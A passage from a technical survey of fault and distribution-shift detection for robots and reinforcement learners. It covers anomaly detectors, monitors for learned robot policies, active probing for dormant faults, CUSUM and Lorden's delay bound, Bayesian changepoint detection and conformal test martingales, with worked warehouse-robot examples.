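Dust on the robot's camera lens can make every reading slightly wrong in the same direction without making any single reading look unusual. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier detectors were poorly suited to such faults because their designers tested them on random noise that was independent at every step, or on constant changes such as stronger gravity. Many of those detectors judge each step only by its prediction error.

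To test the argument, Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents on simulated control tasks with noise already present. At a random moment they changed how each noise value depended on the one before, while keeping the noise equally strong:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the noise at step t and εₜ is a fresh random value. Before the change, φ is 0. Afterwards, each noise value includes part of the previous one or, in a variant, part of the value two steps back. In one scenario, the agent observed only the noise. In a second, the noise distorted the agent's observations, as a failing camera would. In a third, the noise disturbed the state itself and so changed the dynamics.

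Their detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics for each state variable over the last ten steps, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores how unusual this ten-step window is by counting the random splits needed to separate it from normal windows, since unusual windows need fewer. DEXTER averages the scores over all variables. DEXTER+C adds an alarm, which keeps a running sum of the scores and goes off when the sum passes a limit. The researchers chose the limit to give false alarms in about 1% of normal episodes.

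They compared it with PEDM, a leading detector that scores each step by the prediction error of an ensemble of dynamics models. They gave PEDM the same kind of running sum. AUROC in the table is the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal step higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An episode lasts about 200 steps, and a missed change counts as a full episode.

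| Change | AUROC, DEXTER | AUROC, PEDM | Steps to alarm, DEXTER+C | Steps to alarm, PEDM with running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise alone | 0.89 | 0.51 | 19.8 | 200.0 |
| Balancing a pole, medium correlated sensor noise | 0.89 | 0.60 | 13.1 | 133.0 |
| Reaching with an arm, medium correlated noise in the state | 0.51 | 0.55 | 193.6 | 201.0 |
| Balancing a pole, severe outside force | 0.56 | 1.00 | 200.0 | 1.1 |
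| Reaching with an arm, severe outside force | 0.69 | 0.98 | 55.2 | 200.8 |

DEXTER had a higher AUROC than PEDM, which uses prediction error, and its two main rivals from statistics in 30 of the 32 tests with correlated noise. But PEDM detected severe faults in pole balancing much faster, in fewer than three steps compared with at least 50 for DEXTER. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two. This makes sense for a builder who expects both wax and dusty lenses, because a hard stop on wax produces one huge error and dust produces a long run of small ones.

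In the last row, PEDM has a high AUROC because it ranked abnormal steps above normal ones almost perfectly, yet it almost never raised an alarm. A detector with a high AUROC still needs a good alarm rule.

### Monitors for learned robot policies

Robot arms that fold cloth or pour coffee increasingly run on large learned policies, and several recent monitors check what those policies compute for signs of trouble. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, which combines two checks. One compares successive plans, which overlap because many policies plan a short batch of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. A policy in familiar conditions should keep roughly to its earlier plan. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right may hit it.

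Each time the policy plans, Sentinel samples many plans and measures the statistical distance between the old and new distributions over the steps they share. Comparing only two individual plans would be misleading, since the policy generates them with some randomness and two different plans may both be fine. Sentinel adds up the distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds what nearly all successful runs produced.

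A robot can stall or put a box in the wrong place while its plans stay consistent. To catch such failures, Sentinel shows a video of the run to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and asks whether the robot is making enough progress for the time elapsed. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check alone caught 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Its alarms came 9.6 seconds into the run on average. The sample is small, and pushing a chair is a task that tolerates small errors.

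Sentinel's tests also show why unfamiliar inputs alone are a poor sign of failure. When Agia had two simulated arms close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, detectors that compared image features with those from earlier successes flagged every successful run. The consistency check flagged 7% of successful runs and caught 99% of failures.

That performance did not carry over to newer policies. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tested the same consistency check on a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes images and a written instruction, and measured an AUROC of 0.477. Their own monitor reads task progress from the policy's internal activations with a single linear formula. They fit it on successful runs only, labeling each moment with the fraction of the run remaining. During deployment the alarm score is

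score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where t is the elapsed time and μ the average length of a successful run. If successful runs last 60 seconds and the activations indicate after 30 seconds that 80% of the job remains, the score is 0.3.

The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds and separated failed from successful simulated runs with an AUROC of 0.909, but its warnings come late. With false alarms held to 5%, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through a run, 19% by the halfway point and 64% by the end. When a real arm had to pour coffee beans without spilling, the probe's AUROC for recognizing failed moments was 0.26, worse than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that spilled beans are too small in the image to alter the activations much. A progress signal may also be unsuited to detecting spills, since a robot can spill beans and still finish on time.

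Other monitors learn from failures as well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Hide-and-Seek, a detector that uses the policy's action embeddings, the internal numbers from which the policy produces its actions. The training data are labeled only by whether each whole run failed. If every step of a failed run counted as a failure, the detector would learn to flag the normal steps before the mistake. Training therefore pushes the highest suspicion score in a failed run above the highest in a successful one, then raises the average score after the sharpest jump above the average before it. On one benchmark, the detector's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 0.843, compared with 0.712 for a vision-language model that monitored the video. The detector took 0.001 seconds per step, while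 the vision-language model took 2.343 seconds.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to warn of failure before the robot moves. It first learns to recognize impending failure in camera images. It then predicts how the image features will change if the robot carries out its proposed actions, and applies the same failure score to the prediction. The monitor raises a warning if either the current score or the predicted one is too high. Checking a proposal adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy already takes.

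| Monitor | What it reads | Needs failed runs for training | Accuracy | Timing of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Successive plans and video | No | 95% on 20 real runs | 9.6 seconds into a run |
| Progress probe | Internal activations | No | AUROC 0.909 in simulation | 60% of the way through, for failures it caught |
| Hide-and-Seek | Action embeddings | Yes | Balanced accuracy 0.852 on familiar tasks and 0.834 on new ones, for one policy | Close to the start of the failure |
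| ReAP | Images and proposed actions | Yes | Balanced accuracy 0.800 on familiar tasks, 0.677 on new ones for one policy | 40.5% of the way through, counting a miss as 100% |

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the monitors, but ReAP's own figures can be compared with each other. Averaged over its four simulated settings, the alarm came 46% of the way through with the predicted score alone, 49% with the score for the current image alone, and 40.5% when either score could raise it. Predicting ahead therefore gained little time, and most of the improvement came from letting either score raise the alarm.

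ReAP learns what actions lead to from runs before the change, so on a floor coated with matte wax it would predict a normal stop. Hide-and-Seek has a related weakness because its examples of failure also come from before the change. The three 2026 monitors were tested on familiar tasks and, separately, on new ones, but a builder can't assume that either result carries over to a change in physics halfway through a run. The safest arrangement is to keep comparing a dynamics model's predictions with what happened, even if a faster monitor runs beside it.

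### Changes that leave no trace

All these monitors are passive, since they use only the data that normal operation produces. Suppose the warehouse robot normally slows down with its motor and uses a separate emergency brake only when someone steps into its path. If the brake fails on Tuesday and nobody steps out until Friday, the robot's data until then are the same as they would have been with a working brake.

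Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. Let π₀ be the current policy, P₀ the distribution of everything recorded while all parts work, and Pᵢ the distribution once part i has lost some of its effectiveness. The change is dormant when

P₀(data | π₀) = Pᵢ(data | π₀)

for every stretch of data from the change until the next task arrives. A passive alarm depends only on the data, so it follows that

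P(alarm | part i damaged) = P(alarm | nothing damaged)

If the alarm has a 1% chance of firing on a night when nothing is wrong, it has the same chance on a night when the brake is broken. More data or a better network won't help. To detect the fault, the robot has to do something it wouldn't otherwise do, such as pull the emergency brake in an empty aisle.

Nguyen and Huynh's method, Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport, does this before the robot learns what its next task will be. It assumes that at most one part has changed, and only by becoming less effective, so a part at g = 0.5 responds half as strongly as it should.

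1. **Probe.** The method picks a short test movement from a fixed library. It prefers the one expected to reduce the risk to future tasks most per unit of interaction cost.
2. **Locate.** It subtracts the response predicted for a healthy robot from the observed response, then measures how well the remainder matches the pattern expected from a fault in that part. Bayes' rule turns the result into updated probabilities for "no fault" and for a fault in each part.
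3. **Estimate.** The size of the response indicates how much effectiveness is left. The method uses this only if the probe's result was more likely under a fault than without one. This gate prevents ordinary noise from producing a confident estimate of damage that doesn't exist. A few further probes refine the estimate.
4. **Deploy or abstain.** For each possible task the method computes a corrected policy and a lower bound on its return, the total reward it should earn. If the bound is high enough the robot uses the policy, and otherwise it switches to a fallback.

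The correction multiplies each command to the weakened part by c = E[G]/E[G²], where G is the uncertain effectiveness. If G is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, then c = 0.5/0.26 ≈ 1.92. Using only the average effectiveness would give a multiplier of 1/0.5 = 2, so accounting for the uncertainty makes the commands slightly smaller.

The lower bound is

L = μ − σ√((1 − α)/α)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted return, and α is the accepted chance of falling short. At α = 0.1 the square root equals 3. A policy with a predicted return of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05 then gets a bound of 0.75, and if the task requires 0.80 the robot abstains. The bound is only as reliable as the model behind μ and σ.

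In simulated robots with dormant faults, the method detected 75.6% of changes, against 59.5% for the next best approach, and its estimates of remaining effectiveness were about a third more accurate. The benefit was largest for severe damage. When a part was at 20% effectiveness, the policies the method deployed earned an average return of 0.850, against 0.689 for the best alternatives. For mild faults, the advantage disappeared as the response approached the noise level.

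Detection rates also varied between robots, from 99.5% on a simple swimming robot to 16.5% on a humanoid, where a competing method reached 24%. When the next task arrived after only two probes, the method had found 19.8% of the faults, so finding no fault after a couple of probes is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The lower bounds failed in 15.4% of cases. In a harder test, with damage of a severity absent from the calibration data, they failed in 26.7%. Removing the gate raised that to 29.3% but cut the share of tasks the method refused from 64% to 15%. Nguyen and Huynh present the gate as protection against unsupported confidence. It does provide that protection, but the robot refuses most of its tasks in exchange for 2.6 fewer failed guarantees per hundred.

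### Probing on a schedule

A learning agent's own choices can also leave changes dormant. A good learner stops trying actions that did badly, so it won't find out if one of them improves, or if a formerly mediocre action has become dangerous. DARLING, a method by Gerogiannis and colleagues, tests for such changes regularly during learning. It lets an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm run most of the time, but at fixed intervals it takes over for one whole episode and picks every action uniformly at random.

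The data from these probing episodes go only to the change detector. For each combination of state, action and step within the episode, DARLING stores the resulting rewards and next states. It tests each record for a shift in its average. If any test detects a shift, DARLING waits for the episode to end, then restarts the learner from scratch and clears the records.

The share of episodes used for probing is

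αₖ = √(kSAH) / (2√T · log²T)

with S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T episodes in total and k − 1 restarts so far. The formula balances the reward lost to random actions against the reward lost while a change goes unnoticed. Each step earns at most 1, so a probing episode can lose at most H. Over the whole run probing costs at most αₖTH, or √(kSAH³T)/(2 log²T).

Gerogiannis and colleagues measure success by dynamic regret, the gap between the learner's reward and that of the best policy for each episode's true conditions. They prove that with N changes, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(SAH³NT), and that DARLING achieves this order up to logarithmic factors without being given N in advance. The proof requires that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability and that changes are far enough apart to be detected.

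For safety, the second requirement is a serious restriction. In a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and 50,000 episodes (the length of their experiments), the formula gives one probing episode in about 2,600, which loses almost no reward. But even if random actions spread evenly over the states, a particular combination of state, action and step comes up in only one probing episode in 40. Before the first restart, seeing that combination once more would take over 100,000 episodes on average, twice the length of the run.

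DARLING nevertheless earned more reward than every competitor in tests on ten simulated problems, some with an average of 659 changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues say that nearly all these tests broke the assumptions of the proof, so the guarantee doesn't explain the good results. Neither the guarantee nor the results limit how long a dangerous change can stay hidden. A builder who cares about one hazard would do better to test for it directly and often.

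### When a probe is itself unsafe

An episode of random actions is harmless in a simulator, but in a warehouse the robot would accelerate and brake without regard to shelves or people. Regret reflects the resulting collisions only if they lower the reward. One could add a shield, a runtime filter that replaces actions predicted to be unsafe. But then the robot would never try the blocked actions, so changes in their effects would stay hidden and the proof would no longer apply. The shield's predictions may also be based on the old regime, which may no longer hold.

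The robot should therefore leave enough room for a probe to be safe in the worst plausible regime, even if its current model predicts that less is needed. A braking test at 2 meters per second needs 0.34 meters on dry concrete, but 4.1 meters if the floor is as slippery as ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.05. At half a meter per second, the test needs only 25 centimeters even on ice. But a slower test also makes a change in friction harder to detect, because the stopping distance and the difference between floors are both proportional to the square of the speed. Wax adds 68 centimeters to the stop from 2 meters per second, but only 4 centimeters to the stop from half a meter per second. If the robot can measure its stopping distance to within a centimeter, one slow test is enough to detect the wax. If its measurement errors are much larger, it has to repeat the slow test many times,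 and should keep its speed down until it has finished.

Some faults don't show up in a gentle test. A brake that fails only when hot will pass at low speed, so the fault stays dormant under both the probe and the normal policy. Other tests do harm themselves, for instance by wearing out the part or making a robot stop without warning in front of a forklift.

Skipping the test also carries a risk. Suppose the robot needs its emergency brake once a month on average, and the brake fails at a random moment. The chance that the robot needs the brake between its failure and the next test is about 1.7% with a reliable test every night, and about 37% with one every thirty days. A nightly test in a closed aisle is worth the few minutes it takes, but the same test among night workers may cause more injuries than it prevents.

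Nguyen and Huynh's selection rule would need to change to reflect this. It divides a probe's expected benefit by its interaction cost, so if a builder only adds danger to the denominator, the rule can still select a very dangerous probe that is informative enough. The builder should instead remove unsafe probes from the library before the method chooses. If that leaves no test for some part, the builder should treat the part as failed and give the robot only tasks that don't need it until a technician has checked it.

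## Setting the alarm: false alarms against delay

Suppose the warehouse robot keeps its speed at half a meter per second, stops every ten seconds, and treats each stop as a braking test. The error at each stop is the measured stopping distance minus the predicted one. Wax raises the average error by 4 centimeters, but the errors also vary when the floor hasn't changed. If their standard deviation is 4 centimeters, wax shifts the average by one standard deviation. With a cruder sensor and a standard deviation of 16 centimeters, the same wax shifts it by only a quarter of a standard deviation. An alarm that goes off at the first long stop will be wrong many times a night, while one that waits until a change is nearly certain leaves the robot driving on wax without a warning in the meantime. Change-point detection, the branch of statistics that decides from a data stream whether and when its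 distribution changed, makes this trade-off explicit.

### Adding up the evidence

The simplest rule judges each reading alone and raises an alarm if it is extreme enough. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this rule gives the best chance of catching a change at the step when it happens. That suits a robot that will reach its next shelf in one second. But the rule ignores earlier readings, so it is slow to catch small shifts.

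CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a rule that E. S. Page introduced in 1954 to use the earlier readings too. Let f₀ be the distribution of the error before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. For a reading x, log f₁(x)/f₀(x) is positive if x is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before. If the floor changed just before stop k, the evidence for this by stop t is the sum of these logarithms from k to t. Nobody knows k, so CUSUM uses whichever k makes the sum largest. It doesn't have to try them all, because a simple update gives the same result:

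W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t)), with W₀ = 0 and an alarm when W_t ≥ h

The zero stands for the possibility that no change has happened yet. It also keeps months of normal readings from building up a large negative total that later evidence of a change would have to offset.

For a Gaussian error measured in standard deviations, with a mean of 0 before the change and 1 after it, the logarithm is x − 0.5. Errors of 0.3, −0.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.4 give W values of 0, 0, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.4. W falls by an average of 0.5 per stop on a dry floor until it reaches zero, and rises by an average of 0.5 per stop on wax.

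Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection. Xie and colleagues simulate a stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500, a change too small to see in a plot. With h = 2, CUSUM detects the change after 60 steps. With h = 1, it would detect the change sooner, but it raises a false alarm at step 112.

### The shortest possible delay

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected number of steps until an alarm when nothing changes. At one stop every ten seconds, an average run length of 10,000 stops means a false alarm about every 28 hours on average. Run lengths roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 stops is about 10%.

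Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how short the delay can be for a given average run length. Lorden's criterion, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes, is the expected delay in the worst case, meaning the least favorable moment for the change and the least favorable data before it. When false alarms are rare, the best achievable value is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D(f₁‖f₀)

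Here D(f₁‖f₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. It is the average of log f₁(x)/f₀(x) when the readings come from f₁, which is the average evidence per step after the change. For a Gaussian error whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, it equals δ²/2.

In CUSUM, a threshold of h = ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. After the change, W climbs by D per step on average, so it takes about ln γ / D steps to rise from zero to the threshold, which gives the formula. Lorden proved that no other rule can do substantially better as γ grows.

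With an average run length of 10,000 stops, ln γ is 9.21. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes 9.21/0.5, or about 18 stops (three minutes). Detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 9.21/0.03125, or about 295 stops (49 minutes).

| Shift in the average error | Evidence per stop | Delay at a run length of 100 | Delay at 10,000 | Delay at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
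| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 9 stops | 18 stops | 28 stops |
| 1/2 | 0.125 | 37 stops | 74 stops | 111 stops |
| 1/4 | 0.031 | 147 stops | 295 stops | 442 stops |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer, from one every 28 hours to one every 116 days, lengthens the detection delay by only half, while halving the size of the shift quadruples the delay. A builder who wants to detect shifts sooner therefore gains far more from a better sensor than from tolerating more false alarms.

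These figures are first-order approximations, which become accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare. The threshold ln γ is also higher than necessary. For a shift of one standard deviation, a more exact calculation gives an average run length of about 64,000 stops at this threshold. Lowering h from 9.2 to 7.4 reduces the run length to 10,000 stops and the delay to about 15. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the corrected delay is about 153 stops, little more than half the first-order figure. It is safer to set the threshold by simulation and use Lorden's formula for rough planning.

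The formula also requires the builder to know f₁, but nobody knows in advance how slippery the next floor will be. If the builder tunes CUSUM for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is a quarter of that, W still falls by 0.25 per stop on average. The alarm then sounds only after a chance run of long stops, which takes roughly 500 stops to occur. Xie and colleagues describe a generalized version that covers many possible shifts at once. It usually has no simple update, so in practice it uses a window of recent readings.

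### A running belief about the last change

CUSUM stays silent until W reaches the threshold. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead maintain a probability for every possible answer to the question of how long ago the last change happened. They call this time the run length, r. (It is unrelated to the average run length between false alarms.) At each step the run either continues, so r grows by one, or a change resets it to zero. When a reading x arrives, the method updates each possibility as follows:

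- the run continues: P(r + 1) ∝ P(r) · p(x | data from this run) · (1 − H)
- a change occurs: P(0) ∝ Σᵣ P(r) · p(x | data from this run) · H

H is the hazard, the prior probability that a change happens at this step. With a constant hazard of 1/λ, changes come every λ steps on average, and the time since the last change doesn't help predict the next one.

If the errors suddenly grow, long runs predict them badly and lose probability to short ones. Predictions then rest on only a few readings and become less certain. Adams and MacKay ran the method with λ = 250 on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well. The most probable run length dropped to zero where the rock changed abruptly, and the predictions became less certain right afterwards. A robot could use this uncertainty directly by driving more slowly whenever a recent change becomes more probable.

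The prior works like a threshold. If the robot raises an alarm when it is 99% sure of a change, and we assume for simplicity that it knows what the new errors would look like, the evidence must reach about ln λ + ln 99. For a shift of one standard deviation, that takes about 20 stops if the builder set λ to 250, and about 28 if λ is 10,000. Expecting changes too often leads to false alarms, while expecting them too rarely makes alarms late.

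*BLAST* (2025), which applies the method to image data, recommends using any knowledge of when changes occur to set the hazard, and keeping the hazard constant otherwise. If the cleaning crew comes on the first Monday of the month, the hazard can be high that night and low on others. It should never be zero, though, because then the robot could never infer that someone had spilled oil on a Thursday, however strong the evidence.

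*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) adapts a variant of this method to reinforcement learning, with near-optimal guarantees on both false alarms and delay.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Unlike these two methods, conformal test martingales don't need a formula for the distribution of normal errors. They rank each new reading among earlier ones and bet that the ranks won't look random.

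The version in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) first gives each reading a score for strangeness, such as the size of the error. The new reading's conformal p-value is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. Suppose the robot has recorded 99 stops on dry concrete. If the next stop gives a larger error than any of them, its p-value lies between 0 and 0.01. As long as nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the errors.

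An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p. Its average payoff is exactly 1 if the p-values are uniform, so the gambler can't expect to get rich while the floor stays the same. Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games, makes this precise:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α when nothing has changed

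For α = 0.01, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 100. If nothing ever changes, it has at least a 99% chance of never going off. This is a stronger guarantee than a long average run length, because a CUSUM alarm will eventually go off even without a change.

The betting test achieves this generality by ignoring how large an error is. A hard stop on wax from 2 meters per second overshoots the prediction by 68 centimeters, which is 17 standard deviations with the good sensor, and CUSUM raises an alarm at once. The betting test uses only the error's rank, so it counts this stop the same as one that barely beats the old record. With the mild bet above, each such stop multiplies the wealth by about 1.5, and the alarm needs 12 in a row. A steeper bet can raise the alarm after two but loses more of its wealth on each ordinary stop. It therefore makes sense to keep a simple limit on single errors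 alongside any betting test to catch large physical changes.

In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that a threshold of 1/α is often higher than necessary, because Ville's inequality covers the worst possible game. They run the test on many stretches of data in which nothing changed, record the highest wealth in each, and set the alarm just above nearly all of these peaks. With 99 normal nights and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest peak. This gives earlier alarms, but the guarantee holds only for a night of the same length, and only if the 99 nights were normal. Nasvytis and colleagues set the limit for DEXTER+C in a similar way.

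### When the reference absorbs the shift

The standard method adds every new reading to the pool it uses for ranking. After the floor changes, waxed stops enter the pool, so later waxed stops look less and less unusual. Suppose every waxed stop has a larger error than all 99 dry ones. The first waxed stop gets a p-value near zero. By the hundredth, half the pool is waxed and the average p-value is about 0.25. By the nine-hundredth, the average is about 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected on an unchanged floor. If the wealth hasn't reached the threshold by then, it may never reach it.

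Early changes are the hardest to detect because there is little normal data to compare with. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. When the shift was present from the start, the test couldn't detect it because the stream never changed, just as a robot that starts work on a freshly waxed floor would learn that wax is normal. When the shift came early in deployment, only a small fraction of 50 runs raised an alarm.

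As a remedy, *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking every new stop against a fixed set of trusted readings. But reusing the same reference set makes the ranks depend on one another. On an unchanged floor, the chance that a stop has a larger error than all 99 reference stops is 1 in 100. If one does, the chance that the next does too rises to 2 in 101, because the first result suggests that the reference errors happened to be small. A gambler who treated the ranks as independent could therefore win enough on an unlucky reference set to raise a false alarm.

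Shaer and colleagues deal with this by charging each bet a small tax that covers the uncertainty about the reference. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by working out the exact probability of each next rank:

P(next rank is j | earlier ranks) = (1 + number of earlier readings with rank j) / (n + t)

Here n is the size of the reference set and t is the index of the new reading. In all the simulated settings that Shaer and colleagues had used, the main version of this test reached 80% detection earlier than the taxed version.

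A small reference set still limits which shifts any such test can detect. With the tax, a fixed bet can grow only if the shift moves the average p-value by more than the reference's margin of error. At 95% confidence, the standard margin is about 0.14 for 100 reference stops and 0.04 for 1,000. For Gaussian errors, these correspond to shifts of roughly 0.5 and 0.15 standard deviations. With the cruder sensor and only 100 reference stops, the robot could drive on wax for a year without a reliable alarm. Kuang and Xia prove that a fixed reference size limits the power of every distribution-free detector, including theirs.

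Detection also depends on what the gambler bets on. Tests for ranks that are too high or too low miss symmetric changes, where readings become more scattered but stay centered on the same value. A worn brake that sometimes grabs and sometimes slips could produce such readings. The test by Shaer and colleagues had almost no power against these changes within the period that Kuang and Xia studied. A second bet, on readings far from the middle in either direction, detected them.

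### Shifts that come late

A long quiet period causes a different problem by delaying the alarm after a later change. The bet of 1.5 − p is fair on average, but a typical run of fair bets still loses money, just as winning 50% and then losing 50% leaves a gambler with 75% of the stake. On an unchanged floor, this bet typically loses about 4.5% per stop. After 1,000 normal stops, the gambler would need about 124 record-breaking errors in a row to raise the alarm, instead of 12. Betting less when not winning reduces the loss but doesn't remove it.

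Two papers from the autumn of 2026 measured this problem and largely solved it. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the standard method's delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In one example the delay is at least 9% of that time, so a change after 100,000 normal stops would go unnoticed for at least 9,000 more. Versions designed for an average run length γ can have delays of order √γ, while the optimum is of order ln γ. For γ = 10,000, √γ is 100 and ln γ is about 9, ignoring constant factors.

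Their solution is to start a new gambler at every step. One who starts just after the change has lost nothing during the quiet period. The test then combines the wealth of all the gamblers, and the weights determine the kind of guarantee:

- If the weights add up to at most 1, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below α, and the delay is about ln T / D for a change after T steps.
- If every gambler has a weight of 1, the average run length is at least γ, and the delay is about ln γ / D.

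The second result matches Lorden's formula, including the constant, even though the detector is given neither f₀ nor f₁ and has to learn a suitable score from the incoming data. The proof covers only changes that come after the detector has had enough normal data to learn from, so it doesn't apply to early changes, such as a floor waxed on the first day. In a simulation with a fixed score and a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the old method took about 350 times as long as the restarted one to detect the latest changes.

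Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, apply the same idea to the taxed bets on a fixed reference set. They treat each bet as an investment and not betting as holding cash, and they set aside part of the initial money for a new investor who starts at each step. The only settings to tune are the two error levels. In one test, detectors monitored how uncertain a pretrained image classifier's predictions were as its input changed from clean to corrupted photographs. When the change came after 8,000 clean images, the new detector had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the method by Shaer and colleagues.

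Liu and colleagues prove that a detector whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α must become more conservative over time, even if it knows the distributions before and after the change. Its delay for some late changes is at least of order ln(t/α)/D, where t is roughly the time of the change. With α = 0.01 and a shift of one standard deviation after a million stops, the delay is about 37 stops, ignoring constants. CUSUM with an average run length of 10,000 needs about 18, however late the change. The lifelong guarantee is worth the longer delay if a false alarm would shut down a plant. A robot that only has to slow down until someone checks the floor is probably better off with an occasional false alarm and a shorter delay.

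### WATCH: leaving mild changes alone

An ordinary betting test raises an alarm at any detectable change in its scores, harmful or not. WATCH, a system by Prinster and colleagues, tries to adapt to mild covariate shifts and raise an alarm only for other shifts. It runs two tests in parallel. The first monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and uses it to reweight the old data, so that cases resembling the new inputs count for more. The second test ranks the model's prediction errors against the reweighted data.

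Together, the two tests give a rough diagnosis. If only the input test reacts, WATCH has adapted successfully and raises no alarm. If both react, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data for reweighting to work. If only the error test reacts, the right answers have probably changed while the inputs stayed the same, which is a concept shift. In the warehouse, a glossy floor should trigger the input test, and the new meaning of yellow tape should trigger only the error test. But this diagnosis requires someone to tell the robot the right answer for each case soon after it decides.

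Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless covariate shift into medical-expenditure data after 500 test cases. The standard test raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. WATCH adapted to the shift and raised no alarm. In image tests with brightness changes, WATCH raised an alarm at the most severe level but not for a mild change that set off the standard test.

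WATCH also detected harmful shifts quickly. On three datasets with concept shifts, its average delay was between 116 and 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked the model's errors directly (discussed in the next section). When the false-alarm guarantee was weakened to an average run length of 20,000, WATCH needed 102 to 156 cases and the direct method 111 to 193, so the advantage nearly disappeared, and the direct method was slightly faster on one of the three datasets.

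### An alarm inside a reinforcement learner

A robot's readings depend on what it does, so an alarm for an acting system has to separate a changed world from a changed action. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, do this by running CUSUM on learned dynamics models. Their agent has one model for each regime it has met. Each model is an ensemble of neural networks that takes the current state and action and predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state and reward. After every step, the agent updates a separate sum for each known regime k:

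W_k ← max(0, W_k + log [p_k(next state, reward | state, action) / p_current(next state, reward | state, action)])

If another known model fits recent events much better than the current one, its sum passes the threshold and the agent switches to the policy that goes with it. One more sum represents a regime the agent has never met, and it grows when the current model's errors exceed the size the builder set as the smallest worth detecting. If this sum is the one that passes the threshold, the agent starts a new model and a new policy, which begins as a copy of the old one. The agent can return to an old policy when an old regime comes back, unlike DARLING, described in the previous section, which discards what it has learned after an alarm.

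Alegre and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah. During training they added a headwind, disabled or reversed a joint, or changed the target speed. The sums passed the threshold within a few steps of the joint faults and speed changes. When earlier conditions returned, the agent reused the matching policy and performed almost optimally, while two standard learners that each used a single policy did worse. In a harder test the conditions changed every 25 steps, and after training the agent still performed nearly as well as an ideal agent that detected every change immediately.

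The threshold in these experiments was h = 100, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³ per step. If the agent reached 100 within, say, five steps, each step supplied 20 units of evidence, as much as a Gaussian shift of more than six standard deviations would. The experiments therefore show fast detection of drastic changes. Lorden's formula gives a delay of 200 steps at the same threshold for a shift of one standard deviation, and 3,200 steps for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

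The tiny false-alarm rate also assumes that the models' probabilities are correct. A slightly overconfident network assigns too little probability to some ordinary events, and these errors can add up to a false alarm. To limit this, the agent doesn't test for changes until its networks' predictions agree reasonably well about the current regime. It would miss a second change during this warm-up.

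The agent never identified the headwind as a separate regime. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind barely changed the dynamics, so one policy served both conditions with little loss of reward. That is sensible if only reward matters, but for a robot with a safety margin of a few centimeters, a change too small to matter for reward could still cause violations. The builder should therefore use the safety margin to decide the smallest change the alarm must detect.

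The later paper *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses the evidence without waiting for a switch. Its method estimates how probable each observed transition is and adjusts the learner's uncertainty accordingly, so that the learner explores again after a shift.

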